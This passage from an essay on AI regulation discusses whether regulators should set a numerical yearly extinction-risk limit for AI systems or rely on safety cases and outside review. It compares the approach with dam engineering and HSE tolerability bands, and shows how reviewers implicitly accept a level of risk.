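One response is that a limit can be useful even if nobody can prove that a system meets it. A yearly extinction risk limit of 10⁻⁸ would ban the release of any system that might exceed it until its developer could show that the risk was lower. This follows from Russell's view that developers should carry the burden of proof. The ban would also give companies a strong financial reason to look for better evidence, which Kent thought physicists could have done before running their collider.

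Such a limit would ban only systems that a reasonable person would consider dangerous unless given a good argument for their safety. An argument that a spam filter is safe could also contain a mistake, but hardly anyone thinks a spam filter could kill everybody, so the risk would be tiny even if the argument were wrong. People would disagree about which systems the ban covers, and the limit itself would not settle that.

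Used like this, limits of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²³ would all ban the same systems, so the long dispute over slopes and cut-offs would make no practical difference. Most progress in reducing risk would not change the decision either. A developer that cut its system's yearly extinction risk from one in 100 to one in 100,000 would reduce expected deaths from 83 million a year to 83,000, but would still be refused permission. A parliament that wants a ban can pass one directly and state what evidence would justify lifting it.

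The opposite response is to drop the numerical limit and have regulators require specific safeguards, a written argument that the system is safe, and outside review. Dam engineers ended their limit line at one in a million partly because nobody could reliably assess anything lower, and that reason applies even more strongly to AI. Anthropic already publishes risk reports that explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and aims to have independent experts review them. It admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and thinks it would be best for third parties to decide.

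*Open Problems* warns that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, were designed for mature technologies. They cannot rule out unknown dangers and may create a false sense of safety.

Reviewers cannot avoid accepting some level of risk. Suppose they approve a system based on an argument they think has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and they believe a flaw would mean a 10 per cent yearly risk of extinction. They have then accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the upper limit of HSE's tolerable band for the public, even if nobody records it. Campos and colleagues similarly complain that developers set a tolerance implicitly through their choice of safeguards, in a way that most outsiders cannot see.

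A regulator could require reviewers to state the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is. Multiplying the two would give a rough estimate, but that is often enough to refuse permission. If reviewers estimate a risk of one in 1,000 a year, the system would exceed a limit of one in a million even if their estimate were 100 times too high. To grant permission under a limit of 10⁻¹², they would have to be almost certain that they had overlooked nothing.
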